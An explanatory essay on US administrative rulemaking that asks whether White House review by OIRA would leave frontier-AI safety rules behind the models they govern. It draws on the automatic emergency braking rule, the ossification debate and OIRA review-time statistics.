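# Does centralized review of regulations leave AI safety rules behind frontier models?

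## How does centralized review work, and where does it come in the making of a rule?

In the United States, federal agencies write far more law than Congress does. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over a subject, such as car safety, and the agency writes the detailed rules, which companies must obey as law. In 2025, agencies issued 2,441 rules while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

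Before an agency can publish an important rule, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also reviews agencies' budget requests. OIRA's staff check the draft against the law, the president's priorities and the agency's own estimate of costs and benefits. This practice of having one office at the centre of government check agencies' drafts before publication is called centralized review. Several other governments have a similar process.

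Presidents created most of the system of centralized review. Congress created OIRA in 1980 to hold down federal paperwork, and President Reagan gave it power over the substance of rules a year later. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Federal Rulemaking* explains that White House reviewers under President Carter filed public comments after an agency had published its proposal, whereas OIRA under Reagan read the draft before publication and could hold it until the agency had responded. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* has set the terms of review since 1993, and later presidents have kept it with amendments.

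Critics say that centralized review and other accumulated procedures have made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies regulate too late or not at all, a claim known as the ossification hypothesis. If they are right, AI safety rules may always lag behind the models they govern. Testing this requires knowing when White House review happens in the making of a rule.

### One safety rule from statute to effect

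Rules do not all take the same path, since Congress can add or remove steps for a particular program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. But a recent car safety rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, went through all the usual stages. It concerns automatic emergency braking, in which sensors and software detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver does not.

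An agency needs legal authority for any rule. Often it already has a broad power and must decide whether to use it. In January 2016, three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking on all light vehicles. The agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking*, saying it had already done a good deal to encourage carmakers to install the systems. Congress then ordered the Department of Transportation to issue the rule in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021.

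Next, the agency prepares a proposal. NHTSA's staff had to settle what a braking system must be able to do, how to test it and what it would cost. This stage produces a draft proposal and, for an expensive rule, an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the rule's expected effects, usually its costs and benefits. US agencies call it a regulatory impact analysis. Neither document is public at this point.

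At this point any important draft goes to OIRA for the first time. After the review, the agency has a text that it may publish. Outsiders see only an entry in a public log, which gives the title and dates but not the draft.

On 13 June 2023 NHTSA published its proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), which took up 105 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. This began notice and comment, the standard US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone who wants to submit them, and then issues a final rule. The deadline for comments was 14 August, according to NTEA, a trade association for the work-truck industry, and more than 1,000 arrived. NHTSA made a number of changes in response, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a short report by Congress's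 audit agency.

NHTSA then submitted the revised text to OIRA for a second review on 18 January 2024, the trucking magazine Land Line reported in *AEB final rule projected for April, but release date still unknown*. OMB finished on 22 April, according to Land Line's *AEB light vehicle rule approaches finish line*, so the review took 95 days.

NHTSA published the final rule on 9 May 2024. It took legal effect on 8 July, but carmakers did not have to change any cars by that date. The proposal would have given them about three years to comply, and the final rule gave most of them until 1 September 2029. By then new cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. According to GAO, NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost about $354 million a year, or $23 a vehicle, and that the systems would prevent 362 deaths and prevent or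 reduce the severity of more than 24,000 injuries.

Opponents could still sue, or petition NHTSA within 45 days of publication to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its reply that November, lists petitions from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and from Toyota and Volkswagen, among others. NHTSA granted some points but left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance's *Petition for Review* (2025), filed on 17 January 2025, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

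Three days later a new administration took office and told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. In February 2025 the court agreed to pause the case while the Department reconsidered the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026, when the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) described carmakers as in limbo in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. That proposal has to go through public comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

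Five years after Congress ordered the rule, no carmaker yet has to meet it. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained the latest delay by saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars of model year 2025 still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The regulators required more than engineers could yet supply, which is the reverse of the worry about AI.

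### Which rules OIRA reviews

OIRA may review only a significant rule, and the White House order sets out four ways in which a rule can count as one:

- It may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or do material harm to a sector of the economy, to jobs, to public health or safety, or to the environment.
- It may clash with something another agency has done or plans to do.
- It may materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, fees or loan programs.
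- It may raise novel legal or policy issues.

Each agency sends OIRA a list of the rules it is planning and marks those it thinks are significant. OIRA then has ten working days to mark others as significant. Almost any AI safety rule would raise novel legal or policy issues, so OIRA could choose to review it even if it cost little.

An agency cannot avoid centralized review by issuing guidance instead of a rule. Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, told agencies in the memorandum *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that the order also covers guidance documents. The order does not cover rules on military or foreign affairs, except those on the import or export of non-defense goods.

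A rule that meets the first test in the list is "economically significant", and the agency must do much more work on it before OIRA will take the draft. The agency has to estimate, in numbers as far as it can, the benefits and costs of the rule and of the reasonable alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own choice. If the effects pass $1 billion, Clark adds, it must also carry out a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties. Other significant rules need only a simpler assessment.

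President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, in an order summarized in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which restored the old figure of $100 million, as Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* explains. OIRA's public log, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), still gave $100 million in July 2026. President Carter used the same figure in 1978. Because the figure isn't adjusted for inflation, it covers somewhat smaller rules every year. The braking rule, at $354 million, would have exceeded either threshold.

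### The 90-day limit and the possible outcomes

OIRA has 90 calendar days to finish its review, starting the day the agency submits the draft with its analysis. The limit is 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed, and ten working days for early steps such as a notice asking the public for information. Since October 2025, OIRA has promised shorter reviews for rules that remove regulation.

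OMB's director can extend the 90-day review once, in writing, by up to 30 days. The head of the agency can also request an extension, and the White House order sets no upper limit on its length. The 90-day limit is therefore much less strict than it sounds, because an agency that wants to stay on good terms with OIRA can request the delay itself.

On paper, an agency may publish a draft once the review period has expired, provided OIRA has not sent it back. But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company or campaign group cannot sue over a late review. And an agency head, who answers to the same president as OIRA, is probably reluctant to publish before OIRA has responded. Clark states that many reviews end well before 90 days and some end later. The second review of the braking rule ran five days over.

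A review can end in any of five ways, which OIRA records in its log:

- OIRA clears the draft without change.
- OIRA clears it with changes, which the agency has made during the review.
- OIRA returns it for reconsideration, with a written explanation. The usual grounds are weak analysis, or conflict with the law or with the president's policies.
- The agency withdraws it.
- OIRA finds that the draft was not one it should have received.

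Formally, it is the agency that withdraws a rule. The log does not show whether the agency changed its mind or acted on a suggestion from OIRA, which the Congressional Research Service says can encourage agencies to withdraw rules.

OIRA reads some drafts informally before the agency submits them. Those weeks fall outside the 90 days, so the formal review period understates how long OIRA takes to review these rules. Clark recommends early contact with OIRA, reasoning that more coordination before submission gives a rule a better chance of clearing in less than the full 90 days.

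### Objections from the rest of the government

OIRA's staff review a draft rule along with every other part of the executive branch that has an interest in it, including other agencies, the White House policy councils and legal offices. The OIRA official who handles the drafting agency's rules, called a desk officer, sends them the draft, and OIRA passes their comments to the agency. The agency responds or revises the draft, which is then circulated again until no objections remain. During the review, agencies must communicate with each other about the draft through OIRA. After the review ends, the drafting agency may not make substantive changes before publication.

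A rule on frontier AI could attract many such readers. The defense, commerce and energy departments would all plausibly have an interest, and each could raise objections that the drafting agency must address before publishing the rule. If OIRA's head cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the president, or to the vice president acting on the president's behalf.

Outsiders, including companies, campaign groups and members of Congress, may ask for a meeting while a draft is under review. Officials listen but do not discuss the text, and OIRA publishes the date, the names of those present and any papers they handed over.

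### Independent agencies since 2025

Until 2025, independent agencies could publish significant rules without sending them to OIRA. Congress gave these agencies some independence from the president, usually by putting them under a board or commission whose members he could not dismiss at will. Examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

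President Trump ended the exemption with Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025, and Clark gave the agencies until 21 April to comply in full. The main exception is the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy, but the order covers the Fed's rules for banks. Securities and consumer protection regulators now need White House clearance to write rules for AI companies.

### Two separate questions

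The claim that review leaves AI safety rules behind frontier models contains two questions, and the answer to one does not settle the other.

The time centralized review adds can usefully be compared with rule lag, the time from when a government starts work on a rule to when the rule takes effect. In the braking case, 906 days passed between the statute and the final rule, and the second review took 95 of them, roughly a tenth. That share is only a rough guide to how much time review added. NHTSA may have needed some of those 95 days anyway, to finish its analysis or reach agreement with other departments, and the figure leaves out any informal talks before submission.

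How much the time spent in review matters for frontier models depends on how long the other stages of rulemaking take and how the rule is written. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that qualifies when an agency publishes a proposal may no longer qualify by the final rule. A three-month review would look like a serious delay if models improved a great deal in that time, but if the other stages take two years, a government that abolished review would still be regulating models from two years ago. Even a long review might do little harm to a rule that sets duties for whichever models are most capable at the time, while a short one could make a rule outdated if it names a particular test or amount of computing power.

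## What is the ossification hypothesis, and has it survived testing?

At a Duke University conference in 1990, Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described delay in rulemaking as "ossification," the medical term for tissue hardening into bone. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, developed the idea into a theory in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that notice and comment now involved so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies had begun to look for ways around it.

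### McGarity's argument

Law professors mostly accepted the argument without testing it. Twenty years later, Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a public affairs professor, both at the University of Wisconsin, tested it in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. The paper first sets out how each branch of government came to share the blame.

Proponents of the ossification hypothesis mostly blame the courts for slow rulemaking. By statute, a court may strike down a rule that is "arbitrary or capricious". From the early 1970s, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington read that phrase as requiring an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any break with past practice and show that it had considered alternatives. Lawyers call this hard look review, and the Supreme Court seemed to accept a version of it in 1983. An agency that loses in court may have to do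 the work again, so its staff prepare for a lawsuit from the start. McGarity thought that assembling the evidence and drafting the explanation might well take more time than anything else in rulemaking.

The White House and Congress play smaller roles in ossification. Agencies must wait for centralized review and answer OIRA's objections, and they cannot know in advance whether a solution they have worked out will survive review. They must also prepare impact assessments, which McGarity estimated could cost more than $2 million and take a year or more of staff time. Congress also requires agencies to analyze effects on small businesses under the Regulatory Flexibility Act and the burden of filling in forms under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

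If this ranking is right, a government that abolished OIRA would still have slow rulemaking, because the threat of lawsuits would remain.

### Forty years of Interior Department rules

Yackee and Yackee worked out what should have happened after the mid-1970s if rulemaking had ossified:

- Agencies would issue fewer proposals and final rules, because each one costs more.
- Proposals would take longer to become final rules.
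- Agencies would abandon more of their proposals once they saw the opposition.
- Agencies would turn to informal substitutes, such as policy statements, manuals and press releases, which need no public comment.

They looked for these effects at the Department of the Interior, which manages national parks and other public land and decides which species to protect. Its four main rule-writing agencies existed throughout the study period, 1950 to 1990, whereas EPA dates only from 1970. The researchers and their assistants spent over a year searching the Federal Register and found 2,792 proposed and 2,718 final rules from those years. They then compared the years before 1976 with the years after.

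| | Before 1976 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Share of proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

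The figures on speed come from survival curves. Yackee and Yackee treated all the proposals in each period as if they had been issued on the same day, then plotted the share still pending on each day that followed. After about 200 days, 20% of the proposals from the earlier period were still pending, compared with about 60% from the later one. The pending share took roughly two years to fall to 10% in the later period and one year in the earlier one. The curves omit abandoned proposals, so they describe only rules that agencies eventually published.

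Rulemaking at Interior did slow down considerably, but whether it became too slow depends on the standard. Yackee and Yackee used McGarity's, which treated one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s and five years as troubling. Only 17 of Interior's rules, fewer than 1%, took five years or more. The agencies also came to answer public comments more fully. In 1959 the National Park Service dealt with comments in a single sentence that didn't mention what anyone had written. By 1986 it used nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about signs in one Washington park. Yackee and Yackee think this openness may be worth some delay, and they may be right. But nearly five times as many words per rule is also what one would expect if McGarity were right and agencies were writing with judges in mind.

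About four-fifths of the department's increase in the number of rules, which seems to contradict the hypothesis, came from the Fish and Wildlife Service. The agency went from 18 proposals a year to 50 after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 put it in charge of listing species. A surface-mining office that Congress created in 1977 more than accounts for the rest of the increase. Proposals fell by 28% at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and by 20% at the National Park Service. So the added procedures did not stop agencies from issuing rules that Congress had told them to issue. The totals are much weaker evidence about rules that an agency would have had to start on its own initiative.

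Agencies did not abandon more of their proposals either, although the study could not count the ones that officials were deterred from publishing. Yackee and Yackee also found no lasting rise in any of the informal substitutes they counted, which were press releases, secretarial orders, legal opinions and regulations issued without public comment, but they call this test preliminary. Connor Raso, in a student article that they cite, found only about one significant guidance document for every twelve rules at five other agencies between 1996 and 2006.

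The eleven Interior officials interviewed in 2010 did not see informal documents as a replacement for rules, mainly because judges deferred much more to rules that had gone through notice and comment. In 2024 the Supreme Court removed much of that advantage by telling judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so officials might answer differently today.

McGarity told the two researchers over dinner that they were testing the wrong claim. They had asked whether rulemaking is worse than it was, but he meant that it is worse than it should be. They doubted that anyone could test his version. Both objections are fair, since nobody can observe the rules that Interior would have written without hard look review.

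### Rules with and without the extra steps

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) also tested the hypothesis, by comparing proposed rules that faced extra steps, such as OMB review or the small-business analysis, with those that did not. It used records from all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Proposals that faced extra steps did not take significantly longer to become final, and in some cases they moved faster. Economically significant rules were no slower than the others.

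Yackee and Yackee themselves suggest that agencies work hardest on the rules that presidents and Congress care about, and that those rules also attract the extra steps. That explanation is likelier than extra procedure speeding rules up, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of procedure from the effect of priority. The study also measures time only from when the agency publishes its proposal. By then the agency has already written its first impact assessment and been through OIRA once, so the study leaves out two of the steps most likely to cause delay.

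Other researchers reached similar results. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor, examined twenty years of federal data in 2008 and concluded that the administrative state "is not significantly ossified". Nine of the ten agencies she studied in depth took less than two years on average to finish a rulemaking, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). *Ossification's Demise* (Johnson 2008) examined EPA rules from 2001 to 2005 and found little sign that the procedures added by the White House and Congress had slowed them.

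Johnson also gave a good reason to doubt that result. If EPA was avoiding notice and comment for its most contentious rules, the average time for the remaining rules would fall, making the agency look quick.

### Pierce's reply

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University and a longtime proponent of the hypothesis, responded to the Interior study in the same journal issue. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) praised the data, admitted that he was not a neutral observer, and argued that the study did nothing to undermine the hypothesis.

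He objected that the timing started too late, because an agency does much of its work before it publishes a proposal. The courts are partly responsible for this, since they reject a proposal that does not adequately foreshadow the final rule or that leaves out a study on which the agency relied. He cited *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the first substantive document in each file. EPA took a little under four years on average to publish a proposal and another year and a half to publish the final rule.

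The automatic braking rule shows how much the measured length of a rulemaking depends on the starting point. NHTSA published the final rule 331 days after the proposal, so it would have counted as finished within a year in the Interior study. But the proposal came 575 days after Congress ordered the rule.

Pierce is right on this point, and Yackee and Yackee concede that they could not measure the earlier stage. But procedure did not necessarily cause the long preparation. Wagner and her colleagues had no earlier period to compare with. The statute told EPA to base its limits on what the best-performing 12% of plants already achieved, and finding that out would have taken time under any procedure. Their sample is also unusual because EPA issued 73% of the rules after a court had set it a deadline, according to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Wagner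 and her colleagues note that ossification is less likely under a deadline, so other complex rules might take even longer. But campaigners tend to sue over rules that are already late, which would make the sample slower than average.

Pierce's estimate that most of Interior's rules really took six to eight years does not hold up. He took the EPA study's ratio of four years before proposal to one and a half years between proposal and final rule, and applied it to an Interior rule that spent two years in the second stage. Most of the later Interior rules spent less than one year in that stage, which by the same arithmetic gives a total of less than four years. There is also no reason to expect a routine hunting regulation to need as much preparation, in proportion, as a limit on toxic emissions.

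Pierce's more important objection is about which rules the hypothesis covers. He wrote that the vast majority of the thousands of rules issued each year are uncontroversial or have little economic effect, and that agencies can finish them quickly. In his view, ossification affects only rules that raise controversial issues with high stakes. He put these at about a hundred a year, roughly the class that the White House calls economically significant. Pierce thus conceded most of what the Interior study found and gave up the broad claim that notice-and-comment rulemaking in general has ossified. He blamed himself and other supporters for describing the hypothesis too loosely.

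His evidence for the narrower claim was thin, as he acknowledged. He wrote that every study of economically significant rules had found long delays, but that most had looked at only one or a few rules. Scholars tend to write about a rulemaking because it went badly. Yackee and Yackee warn against judging rulemaking in general by such cases, such as the long, unsuccessful attempt by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set workplace ergonomics standards.

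GAO has come closest to measuring how long rules take from start to finish. In 2009 it traced 16 rules at four agencies from the start of work to publication. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. Those took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took nineteen. GAO did not choose the 16 rules at random, and OSHA has to meet a stricter standard in court than most agencies do. Still, GAO's figures are close to what Wagner and her colleagues found at EPA, and well above the one or two years found in studies that measure only from the proposal.

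Pierce also disputed the choice of 1976 as the dividing line. He argued that judges had begun adding requirements in the 1960s and that the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978, so the period before 1976 was already partly ossified. If so, ossification did little to slow Interior, which in that period finished 90% of its rules within a year.

Pierce preferred to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review. His early example was a board of steamboat inspectors that Congress created in 1852. The board faced almost no required procedure and no court review, and within five years it had cut boiler explosions by 80%. His later example was NHTSA, which needed almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. But Pierce chose both cases himself, and they are more than a century apart.

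He suggested using the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes to judge how long is too long. A 1985 study found that EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act, but Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet, as it did for the Interior Department's surface-mining office.

### Does procedure cause the delay?

Showing that important rules take years does not establish that procedure is the reason. A rule may be slow because the science is difficult, the agency is short of staff, or its leaders have other priorities.

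Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar, avoided part of this problem in 2002 by matching US states that had different procedural hurdles. According to The Regulatory Review, he found that party politics affected the pace of state rulemaking but the procedures did not. But few state rules have stakes as high as the federal rules Pierce had in mind.

The evidence on courts is also weaker than the hypothesis needs. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules. Yackee and Yackee report that William Jordan, a law professor, followed 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to the agency. The agency got at least part of what it had wanted in all but five. *Litigating EPA Rules*, a study of EPA's first fifty years of litigation, concludes that the agency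 learned early on to manage the risk through professional analysis and internal controls, and fares far better in court than most accounts suggest. None of this rules out McGarity's explanation. An agency that spends four years preparing its defence may well win, and the threat of a lawsuit can cause delay even if no court hears the case.

The best evidence that high-stakes rules need not be slow comes from two laws that President Obama signed in 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act on banking and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. *What Regulatory Ossification*, an article in the magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, reviewed 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, nearly the same class of rules as Pierce's. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, agencies finished 26 major rules under Dodd-Frank and 35 under the Affordable Care Act. Dodd-Frank required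 hundreds of rules, so the 26 were the ones that got through quickly, and many came from financial regulators that did not have to go through OIRA at the time. But the health insurance rules did go through OIRA. Agencies had a recent statute that specified what to write and a president who wanted it done, and they wrote costly and bitterly contested rules in about two years.

More recent work measures outcomes other than the number of days a rule takes. Liu's *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* uses data from 1999 to 2023 to study how many proposals become final, and how often timetables slip and agencies withdraw rules. Liu relates these outcomes to the careers of the officials in charge, which neither side of the earlier debate had measured.

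The general version of the hypothesis has failed its tests. Agencies did not stop issuing rules, abandon more proposals or, as far as anyone can tell, switch to informal substitutes, and most ordinary rules become final within a year or two of being proposed. A narrower version has survived, in which contested, high-stakes rules often take four to seven years from the start of work, and most of that time can pass before the public sees a proposal. Procedure probably accounts for some of that time, but no study has shown how much, and the rules of 2010 to 2012 suggest that political priority matters at least as much.

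### Where a frontier AI rule would fall

A safety rule for frontier models would belong to the class that Pierce describes, though perhaps not by the dollar test, since requiring a few developers to test their models and report the results might cost less than $100 million a year. But the dollar figure is only a rough guide to Pierce's real criterion, which is controversy with high stakes. The companies concerned can afford to fight a rule at every stage, and the agency would have to defend its answers to unsettled technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

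An AI safety rule could still move quickly under the conditions of 2010, with a detailed statute and a president who wants the rule. Without those conditions, the experience of EPA and OSHA is a better guide to how quickly it would move.

A proposed rule must foreshadow the final one, which would be a particular problem for AI safety rules. Wagner and colleagues observe that a rule has to be nearly final when the agency proposes it if it is to survive in court. If the agency learned during the comment period that newer models behaved differently, it could adjust the details, but a substantially different rule would need a new proposal and another round of comments. In the EPA cases, a year and a half passed between proposal and final rule. With a similar gap, an AI safety rule would rest largely on what the agency knew about models at least a year and a half earlier.

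## How much delay does centralized review itself add?

OIRA's public log gives the dates of each review. In most years since 1994, the average review has taken one to three months. Most rules go through review twice, and for a costly rule the two reviews together take about a tenth of the total time needed to make the rule. But OIRA has held a small number of drafts for years. The log leaves out the time agencies spend talking to OIRA before they submit a draft and preparing for its questions.

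### The slowdown of 2012 and 2013

In 2013 Curtis Copeland, a specialist in federal rulemaking, studied the log on behalf of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in government procedure. Reviews averaged about 50 days from 1994 to 2011. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, according to Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013).

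*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) gives averages from the same log for every year since 1991. Its publisher, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, campaigns for less regulation, but the dates come from OIRA.

| Year | Reviews completed | Average days, economically significant rules | Average days, other rules | Average days, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 690 | 48 | 51 | 51 |
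| 2011 | 740 | 51 | 60 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 69 | 81 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 121 | 143 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 106 | 134 | 127 |
| 2023 | 575 | 77 | 74 | 74 |
| 2024 | 554 | no separate figure | 81 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 40 | 89 | 78 |

During the slowdown, the number of OIRA reviews that exceeded the office's 90-day limit rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. Because OIRA completed far fewer reviews in 2012, the share of reviews over the limit rose even faster, from about one in ten to nearly one in three.

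Copeland also interviewed senior officials from 11 departments and agencies, who spoke anonymously. Several said that reviews had slowed because of worries about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 presidential election. These officials had been waiting for OIRA's approval, so they were hardly neutral. But their account fits the figures, since completed reviews fell by more than 40% in the election year.

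In December 2013 the Conference adopted a statement asking OIRA either to explain publicly why it had held any draft for more than 180 days or to return the draft. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation and whose scholars include McGarity and Wagner, had wanted the Conference to hold OIRA to the limit in the White House order, which the Center read as 90 days plus one extension of up to 30 days.

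### Why the averages lag behind events

A yearly average covers the reviews that ended in that year, whenever they began. A draft that reached OIRA in January 2012 and left in July 2013 would not affect the 2012 average, but would add a review of about 18 months to the 2013 average. The 2012 average of 79 days therefore understates how slow OIRA was that year, and the 2013 average partly reflects drafts that had been delayed since 2012.

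The average review time can rise even as OIRA's backlog shrinks, because all the days an old draft spent there enter the average at once when OIRA releases it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) therefore counted the drafts still waiting. Howard Shelanski became head of OIRA in June 2013 and promised to reduce the number of long reviews. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the queue shrank from 141 drafts to 105, and the number waiting more than a year fell from 38 to 21. Reviews completed in 2014 still averaged 127 days.

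In March 2014, 14 of the waiting drafts had been at OIRA for more than two years. The oldest, an EPA proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials (extremely small particles), had been there for more than three. Like the mildest kind of AI safety rule, it would have required companies to tell the government about a new technology. The Center thought waits this long were a sign of hard-to-resolve conflicts with the president's policy. For an agency planning an AI rule, the chance of such a conflict probably matters more than whether the average review takes 60 days or 80.

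The average for 2025, the latest full year, needs similar care. Agencies withdrew 71 drafts from review in January, when a new president took office, out of about 450 reviews that ended that year, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. Those 71 reviews ended because of the change of government, so their length shows little about how fast OIRA now works. The average also leaves out drafts still under review, including some of the slowest. One is an economically significant proposal on eligibility for food aid, which OIRA received on 24 October 2025 and still listed as pending eight months later.

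In 2025, OIRA took an average of 40 days to review economically significant rules and 89 days to review others. Economically significant rules have had the shorter average in almost every year since 1996. Many of them are annual updates of Medicare payments, which have to come out on time. An AI safety rule that cost less than $100 million a year would probably fall in the slower group. At that group's 2025 average, two reviews would take about six months.

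### Review as a share of the whole

Six months is a long time in AI development, but agencies take much longer to write most important rules. In 2016 the consumer group Public Citizen measured how long rules take, using the Unified Agenda, a list of rules in progress that the government publishes twice a year. It counted each rulemaking as starting three months before the rule first appeared on the list. The group's president, Weissman (2016), told a House subcommittee that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for all completed rules.

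The average for economically significant rules combines agencies with very different timelines. The Department of Labor took 5.4 years, the Department of Energy 5.0 and EPA 3.8, while the Department of Education took less than one. The Department of Health and Human Services, which issues the Medicare updates, wrote 262 of the 736 rules and averaged 1.7 years. The other agencies together averaged about 2.8 years. Rules that began with an advance notice asking the public for information took 4.4 years. At OSHA the average was 12 years, according to Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016).

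In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber compared OIRA's review times with these totals. For economically significant rules, he found that review took 3% to 9% of the total, with an average of 5.8%. He did not say whether he counted one review or both, which matters a lot because a typical rule has two.

His percentages can be reproduced by dividing the average length of a single review by Public Citizen's average for the whole rulemaking:

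| Year | Average single review, economically significant rules | Average whole rulemaking | One review as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 44 days | 1.4 years | 9% |
| 2004 | 35 days | 3.3 years | 3% |
| 2006 | 34 days | 2.1 years | 4% |
| 2010 | 48 days | 2.3 years | 6% |
| 2012 | 69 days | 2.4 years | 8% |

The five shares average just under 6%, and the highest and lowest match Farber's, so he almost certainly counted only one review per rule. Doubling his figure gives about 12% for a rule that OIRA reviews at both the proposed and final stages.

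*Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (Tanglis 2016), another Public Citizen study, gives nearly the same answer. It matched each economically significant rule in the Unified Agenda to its entries in OIRA's log and added up the days of every review the rule went through. Outside the last months of a departing administration, reviews took 115 days on average, or 11% of the average rulemaking time of 2.8 years. Based on the study's yearly averages for rules that OIRA cleared between late January and October, the share ranged from about 9% in several years to 18% in 2013.

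The estimate that review takes up about a tenth of rulemaking time is uncertain mainly because the length of a whole rulemaking is harder to measure than the length of a review. Tanglis concedes that many agencies start work well before a rule appears in the Unified Agenda. For complex rules the real share could be much smaller, since EPA took nearly four years to reach a proposal on toxic air pollution. The data also leave out some of the slowest rulemakings. Public Citizen's 2.4-year figure covers only rules that agencies both began and finished between 1996 and 2016, and another 6,165 rulemakings of all kinds were still unfinished after an average of 3.2 years.

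That window also exaggerates how much slower rulemaking has become. A rule completed in 2001 is in the data only if it took five years or less, while one completed in 2016 could have taken up to twenty. Part of the reported rise from 1.4 to 3.8 years between those dates must come from the method.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, accused Public Citizen of excluding data and creating arbitrary timelines in a dispute over an energy standard for clothes washers, which the Clinton administration finished in its last days. The Forum counted 97 days from proposal to final rule, while Tanglis of Public Citizen counted more than six years from the first public notice in 1994. OIRA reviewed the standard twice, for 34 and 25 days. Those reviews took up less than 3% of the time from the 1994 notice to the final rule, but 45% of the time between OIRA receiving the proposal in August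 2000 and clearing the final rule.

Both percentages are correct. The longer period is the right one for judging how late a rule arrives, and review was a small part of it. But the shorter period shows that if an agency became much faster at everything else, OIRA's review would be one of the largest delays left.

### A test from the independent agencies

Independent agencies lost their exemption from centralized review in 2025, which should show how much delay review adds. Reviews for these agencies averaged only 17 days in the first few months, which suggested that it added very little. But by 1 September 2026 the average for one of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was 70 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026).

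The early average was almost bound to be low, because a count of completed reviews made three months after the start cannot include a review that lasts six months. The Commission sent OIRA four drafts in 2025, and a count at the end of that year would have missed all of them because none had cleared. Three eventually took 117, 140 and 211 days. The fourth, on replacing credit ratings in the Commission's rules, was still pending after 358 days.

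The 70-day figure is flawed because the tracker's average includes four reviews that had not finished. One of them, the draft on credit ratings, adds a day to the total for every day it waits. The 20 completed reviews averaged 63 days, and half of them took less than 50.

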